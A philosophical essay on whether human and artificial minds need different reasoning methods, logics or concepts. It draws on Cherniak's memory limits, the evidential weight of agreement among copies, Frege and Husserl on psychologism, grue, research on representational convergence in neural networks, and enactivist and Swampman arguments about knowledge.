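*Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) describes differences that go beyond how much a mind can store. On the standard model in psychology, human short-term memory holds about six items, each for less than half a minute unless the person repeats it. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but its contents have almost no effect until the person recalls them. Cherniak describes a man who lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. The man knows that flames ignite petrol and that a match has a flame, but he is thinking of the match as a source of light, so he doesn't connect the two beliefs.

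Scientists make the same kind of mistake. At least ten years before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They seem to have treated the first fact as a matter of contamination and the second as a matter of theory.

A mind whose memory separates stored beliefs from the ones it is thinking about has to meet two standards. People forgive someone who fails to connect two beliefs stored in different places, but not someone who fails to connect them while thinking about both. Cherniak argues that this double standard comes from the structure of memory rather than from a quirk of human psychology. Stored beliefs don't correct one another, so a mind of this kind can remove its contradictions only when it brings beliefs to mind, and it has to be more careful then. The argument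 applies to a machine with the same kind of memory, whatever the machine is made of, but not to a mind without this division.

A mind with perfect recall would still need to organise its beliefs. Cherniak notes that a mind that forgot nothing would find it harder to locate what it needed. At a thousand beliefs a second, searching through a million takes about 17 minutes. If the mind keeps them in a thousand files of a thousand each and knows which file to open, the search takes one second. But the mind then seldom considers beliefs from different files together.

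A much faster machine could do that task without files, but not every task. At a billion beliefs a second, it would get through all million in a thousandth of a second. But any two of the three beliefs about Ana were consistent, and the contradiction appeared only when all three were compared. A million beliefs contain about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ sets of three. At a billion sets a second, the machine would need more than five years to examine them all, so it too has to decide which beliefs to compare. Cherniak accepts that the best way to group beliefs isn't the same for every rational creature, since it depends partly on what the creature wants to know.

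### A thousand copies agree

An artificial mind could be copied exactly, which no person can be. Suppose a reasoner is right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind, and that "yes" and "no" seem equally likely before anyone answers. A "yes" from this reasoner multiplies the odds in favour of yes by

0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

and so raises the probability to 80 per cent. If other people are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, each further "yes" multiplies the odds by 4 again. Three people who agree give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5 per cent. A thousand would give odds of 4¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, a number with more than 600 digits.

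Now suppose that the other 999 are exact copies of the first reasoner, with the same information and nothing random in the way they work. Once the first has said "yes", the rest are certain to say it too, whether or not it is true. Each of their answers multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 1, so the total is

4 × 1⁹⁹⁹ = 4

and the probability is still 80 per cent. Three independent people are therefore better evidence than a thousand exact copies.

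Copies can do better than this if they vary. Suppose a flaw in their shared design leads every copy to the wrong answer on 10 per cent of questions, and each copy is independently right eight times out of nine on the rest. A single copy is still right 80 per cent of the time, because 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. A majority vote among a thousand copies removes nearly all the random errors and is right about 90 per cent of the time. A million copies would do no better, because voting can't remove an error that every copy makes.

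People share errors too, since they read the same textbooks and trust the same experts. If a thousand supposedly independent people who were each right 80 per cent of the time all agreed, the most likely explanation would be that they weren't independent, because about 200 of them should have been wrong. So for both kinds of mind, agreement is evidence to the extent that the minds' errors are independent. Counting how many agree often works well among people with different backgrounds, but it is a bad method for a society of copies, which would need to collect different evidence or consult minds of another design.

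### Merging memories and inspecting thoughts

Copies might also separate, learn different things and then merge. Suppose two copies both start with a credence of 10 per cent that a drug works, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each reads a different, independent trial that multiplies the odds by 9, so each ends up at even odds. Averaging their credences gives 50 per cent, but the correct result is

(1 ÷ 9) × 9 × 9 = 9

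or odds of 9 to 1, a credence of 90 per cent. Two copies that were both undecided should become confident when they merge. If they had both read the same trial, though, the merged mind should stay at 50 per cent. To tell these cases apart, it needs to know where each copy's confidence came from.

Two people who compare notes face the same problem and should count each piece of evidence once, but they have to do it through conversation, with imperfect memories of what they read. Minds that could combine their records directly would have a different method, and perhaps a duty to keep those records in a form that can be merged. Merging would take more than adding one memory to the other, since the copies may have come to interpret the same facts differently.

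A mind that could read its own internal states would have another method that people lack. A judge who has seen inadmissible evidence can try to disregard it, but she can't find out what she would have decided without it. An artificial judge could restore a copy of itself from before it saw the evidence, show the copy everything else and compare the verdicts. People approximate this by having a second examiner mark an exam without seeing the first mark. Popper's followers should count comparing verdicts with an earlier copy as a powerful new form of criticism.

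Self-inspection also takes computation. Suppose that a machine records every step of its thinking, and that examining one recorded step takes ten new ones. Even if it did nothing else, it could examine at most a tenth of its record, because the examination adds to the record. It would have to choose what to inspect, and a flaw in its design could affect the choice. Seeing all its internal states also wouldn't guarantee that the machine understood them, just as a person couldn't learn what a thought meant from a complete map of their brain.

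### One rule with different inputs

A defender of substrate independence can accept all of this. The best version of the reply is that a single general rule determines the right method from a thinker's resources, design and circumstances. The right method varies because these vary between thinkers, much as one formula for braking distance gives different answers for a lorry and a bicycle.

Decision theorists have tried to write such a rule. Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, proposes weighing the expected benefit of further computation against the loss from acting on a partial result. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) treats a decision-maker as choosing between programs, each with a penalty that may reflect its running time, its memory use or the difficulty of finding it. The decision-maker can also be wrong about how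 long a program will take.

Suppose someone pays 2 dollars for correctly saying whether 9,991 is prime, pays 1 dollar for declining to answer, and charges 1,000 dollars for a mistake. A person can test the number by dividing it by each of the 25 primes below 100, which may take just over four minutes at ten seconds a division. If she values her time at 30 dollars an hour, the work costs about 2.08 dollars, so she should decline. A computer can do the divisions for almost nothing, so it should answer. Both follow the rule "choose the procedure with the best expected result after subtracting the cost of thinking". Knowledge matters as well as speed, because someone who notices that 9,991 is 100² − 3² can see at once that it equals 97 × 103, and should answer.

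This rule implies that a thinker should think for longer when thinking takes fewer resources, and should check more carefully when mistakes do more harm. The rule would be wrong if two thinkers with the same goals, abilities and situation ought to weigh these two factors in opposite ways.

But no thinker can apply it to every decision about how long to think. Making that decision also takes time, so the thinker would first have to work out how long to spend on it, and so on. Cherniak raised this regress as an objection to the idea of choosing every inference by calculation. He suggests that natural selection ended it for people by building in some choices about what to think about. Engineers, or an earlier round of learning, could do the same for a machine. The general rule then serves as a standard for judging the habits a thinker relies on, and two minds can meet that standard with quite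 different habits.

The rule is also unfinished. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) said that a complete decision theory that accounts for the computation used in deciding was still a goal, and called some existing models of limited reasoners "somewhat ad-hoc". It added that even with a correct definition of the best decision, finding a procedure for reaching it might still take a lot of work.

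Letting design count as an input creates a more serious difficulty. If the rule is just "use whatever method suits your design", it applies to every possible thinker but gives no information about how any of them should think. Cows and cats both eat what they can digest, but they don't have the same diet. The reply therefore saves the claim about methods only by making it uninformative. A substantive version has to specify in advance which features of a design matter and why. The calculation about copies does this by making the weight of agreement depend on how independent the errors are.

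Shared constraints still hold when designs and resources differ, and resource limits add another, since every finite mind has to leave some of its beliefs unchecked. Shared norms still apply as standards for results. Contradictory beliefs include at least one error, and nobody should count the same evidence twice. But how far a thinker is obliged to meet these standards depends on what it can do. Thinkers don't all share a single method, unless "method" means something as general as guessing and looking for errors. They do share the same reach if they can add time and memory without limit, because one mind could then emulate the other's methods, but not if they have a deadline. A person and a machine might both be able to test a theory by comparing a trillion cases, but if the machine takes an afternoon and the person would take 30,000 years, the person needs a different way to find out whether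 the theory is true.

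## Could another mind use a different logic or different concepts and be equally right?

The person and the fast machine need different methods, but they would still agree about what a contradiction is and which cases the theory covers. Another mind might disagree even about that, because it might reason by rules that contradict ours or sort the world into kinds of thing that no human language has words for.

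### Laws of thought and laws of truth

Many philosophers in nineteenth-century Germany held that the laws of logic describe how human minds work, a view called psychologism. If psychologism is right, a machine whose mind was designed differently could have a different logic that was just as good for it. The view was disputed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill's *Logic* (1843) had an enormous influence on both sides.

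Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, attacked this view in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), singling out the philosopher Benno Erdmann. Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours and who act on them. Because he took arithmetic to be part of logic, such beings might put two apples in an empty bag, add one more and conclude that the bag holds four. A logician who treats the laws of logic as psychological laws could only report that one set holds for them and another for us. Frege called their thinking a previously unknown kind of madness. He argued that being true is different from being taken to be true, even by everybody, so the bag holds three apples whatever anyone concludes.

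Some of the confusion comes from the word "law," which can mean a description of how people think or a rule for how they should think. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both Frege and the philosopher Edmund Husserl distinguished the two. For example, "people expect tails after three heads" may accurately describe gamblers, but it is a bad rule for predicting coin tosses.

Frege admitted that his case had a limit, because logic can justify one of its laws only by deriving it from another, and so cannot justify its most basic laws. He also granted that people can imagine beings who reject a law they themselves cannot give up, such as the law that everything is identical with itself. But he thought people cannot suppose that those beings are right.

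In 1900 Husserl argued that truth relative to a species makes no sense at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that claims are true only because of the way some species' mind is built.
2. If no such minds existed, nothing would be true.
3. But then it would be true that nothing was true, which is a contradiction.
4. A world without minds is perfectly possible, so the supposition must be wrong.

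Someone who says that a claim is "true for us and false for them" must therefore mean something else by "true", perhaps only that we believe it and they don't. Husserl relies here on the law of non-contradiction, which is part of what is in dispute, so a relativist might object. But anyone who lets a claim and its denial both stand can't use the claim to rule anything out, including Husserl's view.

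Broadview Press's *The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (2011) discusses whether Frege's beings are possible. Before calling them mad, an interpreter would have to rule out a misunderstanding. If the beings wrote 2 + 1 = 10, the most likely explanation would be that they use base three, in which the equation is correct.

Popper followed Frege in rejecting psychologism, as Constant notes in *Frege's Anti-Psychologism and the Problem of the Objectivity of Knowledge*. Deutsch's claim about all thinkers depends on that rejection, because if the standards of criticism were only facts about human psychology, we would have no reason to expect an AGI to share them.

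### An argument that never reaches its conclusion

Frege could call such beings mad, but he might not have been able to talk them out of it. In a short dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, Achilles tries to make a Tortoise accept a simple piece of reasoning:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
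- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on forever.

A rule of inference is something a thinker does, so adding the rule to the thinker's beliefs doesn't make the thinker apply it. A computer could store the premises A, B, C, D and a million similar sentences without ever printing the conclusion Z. To get Z, a programmer would have to add an instruction, such as "when the memory contains both P and 'if P then Q', print Q".

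So no argument can persuade a mind that lacks rules of inference, but that doesn't make the mind equally right. A broken calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 can't be argued with either, and it is still wrong. The Tortoise draws no conclusions that could compete with those of Achilles, so it isn't a rival reasoner.

Carroll's regress is still uncomfortable for everyone else, because people can't defend their most basic rules by argument without using some of them. Popper's followers should mind this less than most philosophers do, because they think nobody can finally justify a theory either, and they ask only whether it survives criticism. But criticism needs some logic too, so a thinker can't question all of its logic at once.

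### Changing logic for a reason

In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no belief is safe from revision, not even a law of logic. He compared a person's beliefs to a web that meets experience only at its edges. When a prediction fails, some belief in the web has to change, but it could be any of them. As an example, he mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, which says that for every claim, either it or its denial is true.

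Quantum theory has also inspired a logic that drops another familiar rule, that "P, and either L or R" is equivalent to "either P and L, or P and R". Let P be the claim that a particle's momentum lies in a certain narrow range, L that the particle is in the left half of space, and R that it is in the right half. In quantum theory, if P is certain, neither L nor R can be. In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic in which "P, and either L or R" can be true while "either P and L, or P and R" is false. Most physicists have preferred to keep ordinary logic and give up the idea that a particle always has a definite position.

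Quine gives a good reason to think that people may have got logic wrong, but not that two conflicting logics could be equally right. If quantum theory ever justified dropping a logical rule, it would do so for every mind, biological or artificial. *The Case Against Quine's Case for Psychologism* adds that people who treat logical laws as laws about real events still haven't answered Husserl's question about what sort of evidence could support those laws. Observing particles or brains can show what happens, but it is much less clear how it could show that a conclusion has to follow.

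A better example of two logics that may both be right comes from mathematics. Is there a pair of irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational? Let s be √2 raised to the power √2. If s is rational, then a = b = √2 is such a pair. If s is irrational, take a = s and b = √2, because

s^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2

Either way, such a pair exists. Mathematicians called intuitionists reject this proof because it doesn't determine which pair works. For them, proving "A or B" means proving A or proving B, so they don't accept excluded middle as a general law.

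An artificial mathematician could use only intuitionist logic and never make a mistake. In the arithmetic of whole numbers, everything an intuitionist can prove is also a theorem of ordinary mathematics. In 1933 Gödel showed that a translation also works in the other direction. If "A or B" is replaced with "not both not-A and not-B", and "there is" is translated similarly, every theorem of ordinary arithmetic becomes one that intuitionists accept. Much of the apparent conflict is therefore about what "or" and "there is" mean. Quine later said that someone who denies a basic law of logic has only changed the subject.

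Stephen Stich, who co-wrote *Reason and Rationality*, argued in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that there may be several good ways to reason, because how good a way is depends on what the reasoner values. Most people assume that they should value true beliefs, and Stich asked why. He imagined a man who had a true belief about when his flight left, caught the plane and died when it crashed. If the man had wrongly believed that it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived.

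Stich also pointed out that there are many ways to match beliefs to the world. Normally, "water" refers to H₂O, so a belief about water is true if H₂O is as the belief describes. Someone could define "true*" in the same way, except that "water" also refers to any other liquid that looks and tastes like water. Stich saw no reason why everyone must prefer true beliefs to true* ones.

He is right that a true belief can be harmful. But whether a way of reasoning serves someone's goals is a matter of fact, and two minds with opposite goals could agree about it, just as they could agree that the plane crashed and that the man would have survived if he had missed it. His view is also a weaker objection to Deutsch, whose claim covers only thinkers that create explanations. Different values could lead those thinkers to try to explain different things without making a bad explanation good.

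### Green and grue

Two minds with the same logic can still disagree about emeralds. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. If the date is the start of 2030, "green", "blue", "grue" and "bleen" apply as follows.

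| Word | Things examined before 2030 | All other things |
|---|---|---|
| Green | green | green |
| Blue | blue | blue |
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |

Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two rules predict different colors for an emerald that a miner digs up in 2030.

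Goodman argued that whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions the date. Logic gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. A preference for short descriptions doesn't settle the choice either, since a universal machine with "grue" built in would need a longer program for "green".

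Quine suggested that natural selection gave people a useful sense of which things are alike. But selection has so far worked only on events before 2030, so ancestors who looked for grue leaves would have picked exactly the same leaves as those who looked for green ones.

A physical difference between green and grue is more promising. An eye would have to track the date to go on detecting grue things after 2030, but not to detect green ones. The explanation of emeralds' colour doesn't involve a date either: traces of chromium in them absorb some wavelengths of light and let green through. A speaker of the grue language could rewrite the chemistry to include a date, but 2031 would work as well as 2030, so by Deutsch's standard the new theory would be easy to vary.

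A mind can use strange concepts without making strange predictions. If it thought only in terms of grue and bleen, it could predict that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be bleen. It would then expect green stones, as people do, and would be equally right. If it predicted grue stones, it would expect blue ones and would almost certainly be wrong. Different concepts can therefore state the facts equally well, even though some are a much worse basis for generalising.

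### Comparing what networks have learned

Since logic leaves so much freedom, we need experiments to find out whether separately built learners arrive at similar concepts. Neural networks make such experiments possible. When a network processes a picture or a sentence, it produces a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers compare two networks by checking which items have similar representations in each. They don't compare the lists number by number, because the tenth number in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other.

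Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found each item's k nearest neighbours in both networks and counted how many were the same:

score = average over all items of (shared neighbours ÷ k)

Suppose k is 4 and the item is a picture of a wolf. One network's nearest pictures show a dog, a fox, a coyote and a bear, and the other's show a dog, a fox, a cat and a sheep. Two of the four pictures are the same, so the wolf scores 0.5. If both networks have the same nearest pictures for every item, the final score is 1.

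Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks that differed in their design, training goals and data. Those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more closely than the weak ones did. They then used captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare vision networks with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision networks. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's view that an ideal reality lies behind what people perceive.

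They offered several reasons to expect this. A network that has to solve more tasks has fewer solutions open to it, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also gave a mathematical argument about an idealised learner that decides how similar two things are by how often they occur together:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

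If cherries and the colour red each appear in 1 scene out of 100, they would appear together by chance in 1 out of 10,000. If they actually appear together in 1 out of 500, the ratio is 20, and its logarithm to base 2 is about 4.3. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description, this ratio is the same for the pictures as for the descriptions, so a learner that only sees and a learner that only reads will end up with the same similarities.

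Real pictures and texts don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that language may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse. Their highest score for agreement between text and picture networks was only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 with ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the agreement was real, but on average the networks shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

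### How much of the agreement survived

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size inflates many measures of similarity. On measures that compare all the items at once, networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers can seem alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Larger networks would therefore seem to converge even if they had learned nothing in common.

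Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which captions went with which pictures and counting only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one popular measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which things are close together, but not about how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' idealised argument implies agreement about distances, which their main measure doesn't test.

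The agreement extends beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of connections and compared which pairs were linked. More capable networks agreed more about this overall structure too. The agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths, though the stricter versions of this test were severe. On the middle setting, a link counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a full match if one network puts the two items 10 per cent further apart than the other does.

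The most damaging test comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), in which Koepke, Zverev and colleagues suspected that networks agreed on 1,024 items partly because there were so few to choose from. If a collection contains only two cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in both networks. In a collection of millions, a vision network may match a car with one photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches it with a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score between pictures and text fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so the harder test doesn't fully explain the fall.

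Koepke and colleagues found that image and text networks still matched, however large the collection, when the nearest 1 per cent of items counted as neighbours. The networks therefore share broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words. Better language models tended to match vision models more closely, but this trend levelled off among recent models, at least when their quality was measured by reasoning tests.

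*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more alike before training (similarity 0.864) than after it (0.612), and concluded that learning pushes them apart. It attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. Gröger and colleagues found that network size inflates the similarity measure used in the paper, so the comparison deserves some caution. Still, networks that are similar after training may have started out similar.

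Another difficulty is what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which resembles the problem of grue. Suppose a network produces a certain pattern of activity whenever it processes a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it processes a blurry picture of a fox. The pattern might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent "dog or blurry fox". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that two networks could have matching patterns even if what each pattern represents is unsettled, so the match can't show that both have found the same underlying reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what the networks are converging to.

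### Brains, bees and satellites

Brains are an important comparison because nobody built them to resemble neural networks. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes work by Hosseini and colleagues, who found that where networks agree with one another, they also tend to match the brain. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 162 vision networks, where those that shared more features with the others better predicted people's judgements, with a correlation of 0.76. The study also tested the shared features against recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques.

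This is evidence that different materials can support similar representations, but it doesn't show that the representations would be similar regardless of what the learner had seen. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained three copies of the same network from scratch on 10 million images each. The first was trained on ordinary photographs, the second on satellite images, and the third on microscope images of cells. They then compared each network's activity with brain recordings from people looking at everyday scenes.

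All three networks became more like the brain as they learned. The network trained on ordinary photographs came to resemble the brain most in nearly every region, while the other two matched it best in areas that handle the early stages of vision. Streets, coastlines and cells all have features such as edges, so any system that learns from images may need to detect them. Resemblance at later stages seems to depend more on being trained on images of the kinds of things people see.

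In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) explain such results without assuming a single best representation. (*Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular animal perceives it.) A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red. They argue that a bigger brain and more data would not make it represent flowers as people do, because its senses, body and goals would still be different. They think learners agree to the extent that they face the same demands, but allow that some representations may be common to all animals, since sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle.

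### Concepts that depend on scale

Physicists use different concepts at different scales, and some critics take this as evidence against a single natural set of concepts. A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A full classical description would need at least six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity, but an engineer can work with just the air's pressure, volume and temperature. A single molecule has no temperature. Radiation does have one, although it contains no molecules, so temperature can't simply be the average energy of moving molecules. Likewise, a lens designer can treat light as rays, but rays can't describe the fringes that appear where light waves interfere.

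John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, uses gases to argue the opposite. He argues that collisions between molecules quickly erase nearly all the detail, so energy, volume and the number of particles contain almost all the information that could help any observer predict the gas's state a little later. On this view, these quantities are natural because of how gases behave, whatever mind studies them.

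He is probably right about observers who interact with the gas as a whole. A tiny machine that could track individual molecules would have less use for temperature, at least over very short times. But its description and the engineer's could both be correct, and either observer could learn the other's. Physics therefore supports a modest pluralism, in which different sets of concepts are right for different purposes, but not the idea that the same emerald could be green for one mind and blue for another.

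### Learners with the same teachers

Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs people took, captions people wrote and tasks people chose, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds in general. Perhaps every capable mind develops roughly the same concepts, or perhaps learners do so only when their data and tasks come from people. Both hypotheses predict that networks trained on human photographs and captions will agree, so observing that agreement hardly favors either one. Even pictures and text aren't independent sources, since a caption records what a person noticed in a picture.

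Networks that learn about molecules and materials provide somewhat better evidence, because atoms don't depend on human categories. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared 59 such networks in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). Some read chemical formulas as strings of letters, while others used the positions of atoms in space. Their representations were similar, and the networks that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had representations closer to those of the best network. But much of the training data came from simulations based on theories that people devised, and the training data affected a network's representations more than its architecture did.

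Edamadaka and colleagues also gave the networks structures very unlike those in their training data. Nearly all the networks produced representations that contained little information. By some measures of overall similarity, these representations were more alike across networks than those of familiar structures, even though the networks' predictions were worse. Learners can therefore represent things similarly because they lack the same knowledge.

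A stronger test would compare capable learners with different senses, tasks and data. Bosch and colleagues recommend studying smell and echolocation, for example, along with networks with less familiar designs. If such learners still grouped things as people do, the agreement would be much harder to attribute to human influence. If they didn't, researchers would still need to check their predictions before deciding that any of them was wrong.

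## Does knowledge require a body, a life or an evolutionary history?

Comparing two learners' predictions assumes that both have beliefs about the world. Several philosophers deny that machines do, arguing variously that a knower also needs bodily skill, a life to protect, or the right kind of past. If what machines lack is biological, they could never know anything, and a thesis about biological and artificial thinkers would apply only to the biological ones. But it might be a property that living things happen to have and that engineers could give to machines.

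A thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, quoted in Ruth Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996), helps to tell these possibilities apart. Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body dissolves and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to go on writing his articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them.

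Swampman and Davidson have the same material and design, and differ only in their past. So any theory that implies Davidson knows things and Swampman doesn't must distinguish them by their past rather than by what they are made of.

### Skills that nobody can write down

In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that people can know more than they can tell. He called this tacit knowledge, and one of his examples was cycling. A leaning cyclist stays up by steering into a curve. The radius r of the curve depends on the speed v and the angle of lean θ:

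r = v² ÷ (g × tan θ)

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Cyclists conform to this formula without having heard of it, and memorising it is no help to someone who keeps falling off.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the same kind of knowledge against artificial intelligence in 1972, when most AI programs applied rules that people had written. His argument was roughly this:

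1. Experts rely on skills that nobody can fully state as rules.
2. Applying a rule also takes skill, because a rule about when to apply it would need a further rule, and so on.
3. A computer can only follow rules that someone has stated.
4. Therefore a computer can't know what an expert knows.

The first two premises have held up well, and the second resembles the regress in the story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The third is false of machines that learn. Reil's simulated walker kept its balance with settings that none of its programmers knew. A chip that runs a neural network follows stated rules for adding and multiplying, but those rules describe the network's skill no better than the chemistry of neurons describes how to ride a bicycle.

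Dreyfus recognised that neural networks were different from the symbolic programs he had criticised. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a similar body. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than that knowledge requires a human body. A machine with a different body might learn other skills and notice other similarities, as a bee does, and what it learned could still be knowledge.

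### Having something at stake

Enactivists hold that knowing is part of how an organism keeps itself alive. A cell, for example, makes the membrane and enzymes it needs to survive. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. A bacterium that swims towards sugar uses the sugar to rebuild itself, so finding it is good for the bacterium. A thermostat set to 20 degrees also responds to its surroundings, but 20 degrees is the right temperature only for the people in the room.

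The case against machines then runs:

1. A knower must have standards of its own for getting things right or wrong.
2. Only a system that has to act to stay in existence has such standards.
3. Only a self-producing system has to act in that way.
4. Today's computers don't produce themselves.
5. Therefore they don't know anything.

*Enaction for QBists* (2024), which relates enactivism to an interpretation of quantum theory, concludes that an AI without a body cannot perceive, think or understand.

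*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that self-production requires more than a body, so having a body doesn't by itself make a robot self-producing. A robot may need nothing from outside except electricity for its batteries, whereas a cat has to turn the mice it eats into its own tissue.

A better reply is that the definition of self-production doesn't mention any material. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, quote Maturana and Varela as saying that the components' properties "are irrelevant and can be any", apart from those that let them take part in the system's processes. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, used a computer simulation as their minimal example. In it, a catalyst on a grid turns loose particles into links, the links join into a closed chain around the catalyst, and new links repair the chain when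 old ones decay.

A sceptic could answer, as Searle did about simulated storms, that a simulated cell doesn't really produce anything. Bich and Arnellos argue that self-production is possible only where the parts can transform one another as molecules do, which excludes a robot made of fixed parts but not an unfamiliar chemistry. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), strict enactivists require metabolism, while "soft" ones allow synthetic forms of self-maintenance. *OpenLife* (2026) applies a soft view to agents built on language models, requiring only that an agent's own activity contribute to its continued existence. A program that had to earn the money for its own electricity, and stopped when the money ran out, would seem to meet that requirement.

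Enactivism therefore sets a condition that machines could in principle meet, although almost none do today. But it's doubtful that knowledge requires this condition. Stich's traveller would have been saved by a false belief about his flight, which shows that a belief can help someone survive without being true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid whether or not its discovery mattered to Claude, and on the Popper–Deutsch account that validity is enough for knowledge. Someone who thinks that knowledge needs a believer can still ask whether anything without a stake in the world has beliefs.

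A weaker version of the view fits substrate independence better. In *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, Kyambadde (2023) argues that felt states are essential to how people form knowledge and direct their own problem-solving, but that a machine could reproduce what those states do. Thirst makes a person look for water, and a falling battery level could likewise make a robot drop its other tasks and look for a socket.

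Self-maintenance isn't enough for creating explanations either, since every cell maintains itself and no cell on its own has explained anything. The blogger sweetlyrational argues that self-maintenance is independent of the substrate, and that a non-biological system with a sufficiently complex form of it would have everything that Hall attributes to "universal explanatory creativity". A theory of explanation still needs to describe how that complexity would enable a system to create explanations.

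### What a state is for

Swampman breathes, digests and can starve, so an enactivist has no obvious reason to deny that he knows things. Millikan denies it because she thinks a state's meaning depends on its history. Her theory is a form of teleosemantics, which explains meaning by function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) compares representations to organs. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why natural selection kept hearts.

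*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of a toad. Toads with a certain inner state were better at catching flies, so selection favoured the state. If a toad snaps at a pellet, it has made a mistake, because the state is for catching food. Without that history, one could say only that the toad snaps at small dark things. The argument about Swampman is:

1. A state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it.
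2. To misrepresent is to fail at what the state is for.
3. What a state is for depends on which past effects explain why it exists now.
4. Swampman's states have no such past.
5. Therefore they don't represent anything.

Millikan remarks that if Swampman's brain makes good cannibal soup, then that is as much its function as thinking.

Millikan's opponents say that Swampman's present dispositions are enough to determine what his thoughts are about, even without a history. He is disposed to think "there's my wife" when he sees Davidson's wife, so the thought must be about her. Millikan replies that he would also think it if he met her double from Australia, and wouldn't think it if he met her in a good enough disguise. To count these cases as mistakes, we have to say which conditions are normal for recognising her. For Davidson, those conditions depend on how he learned to recognise her, but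 Swampman never learned to recognise anybody.

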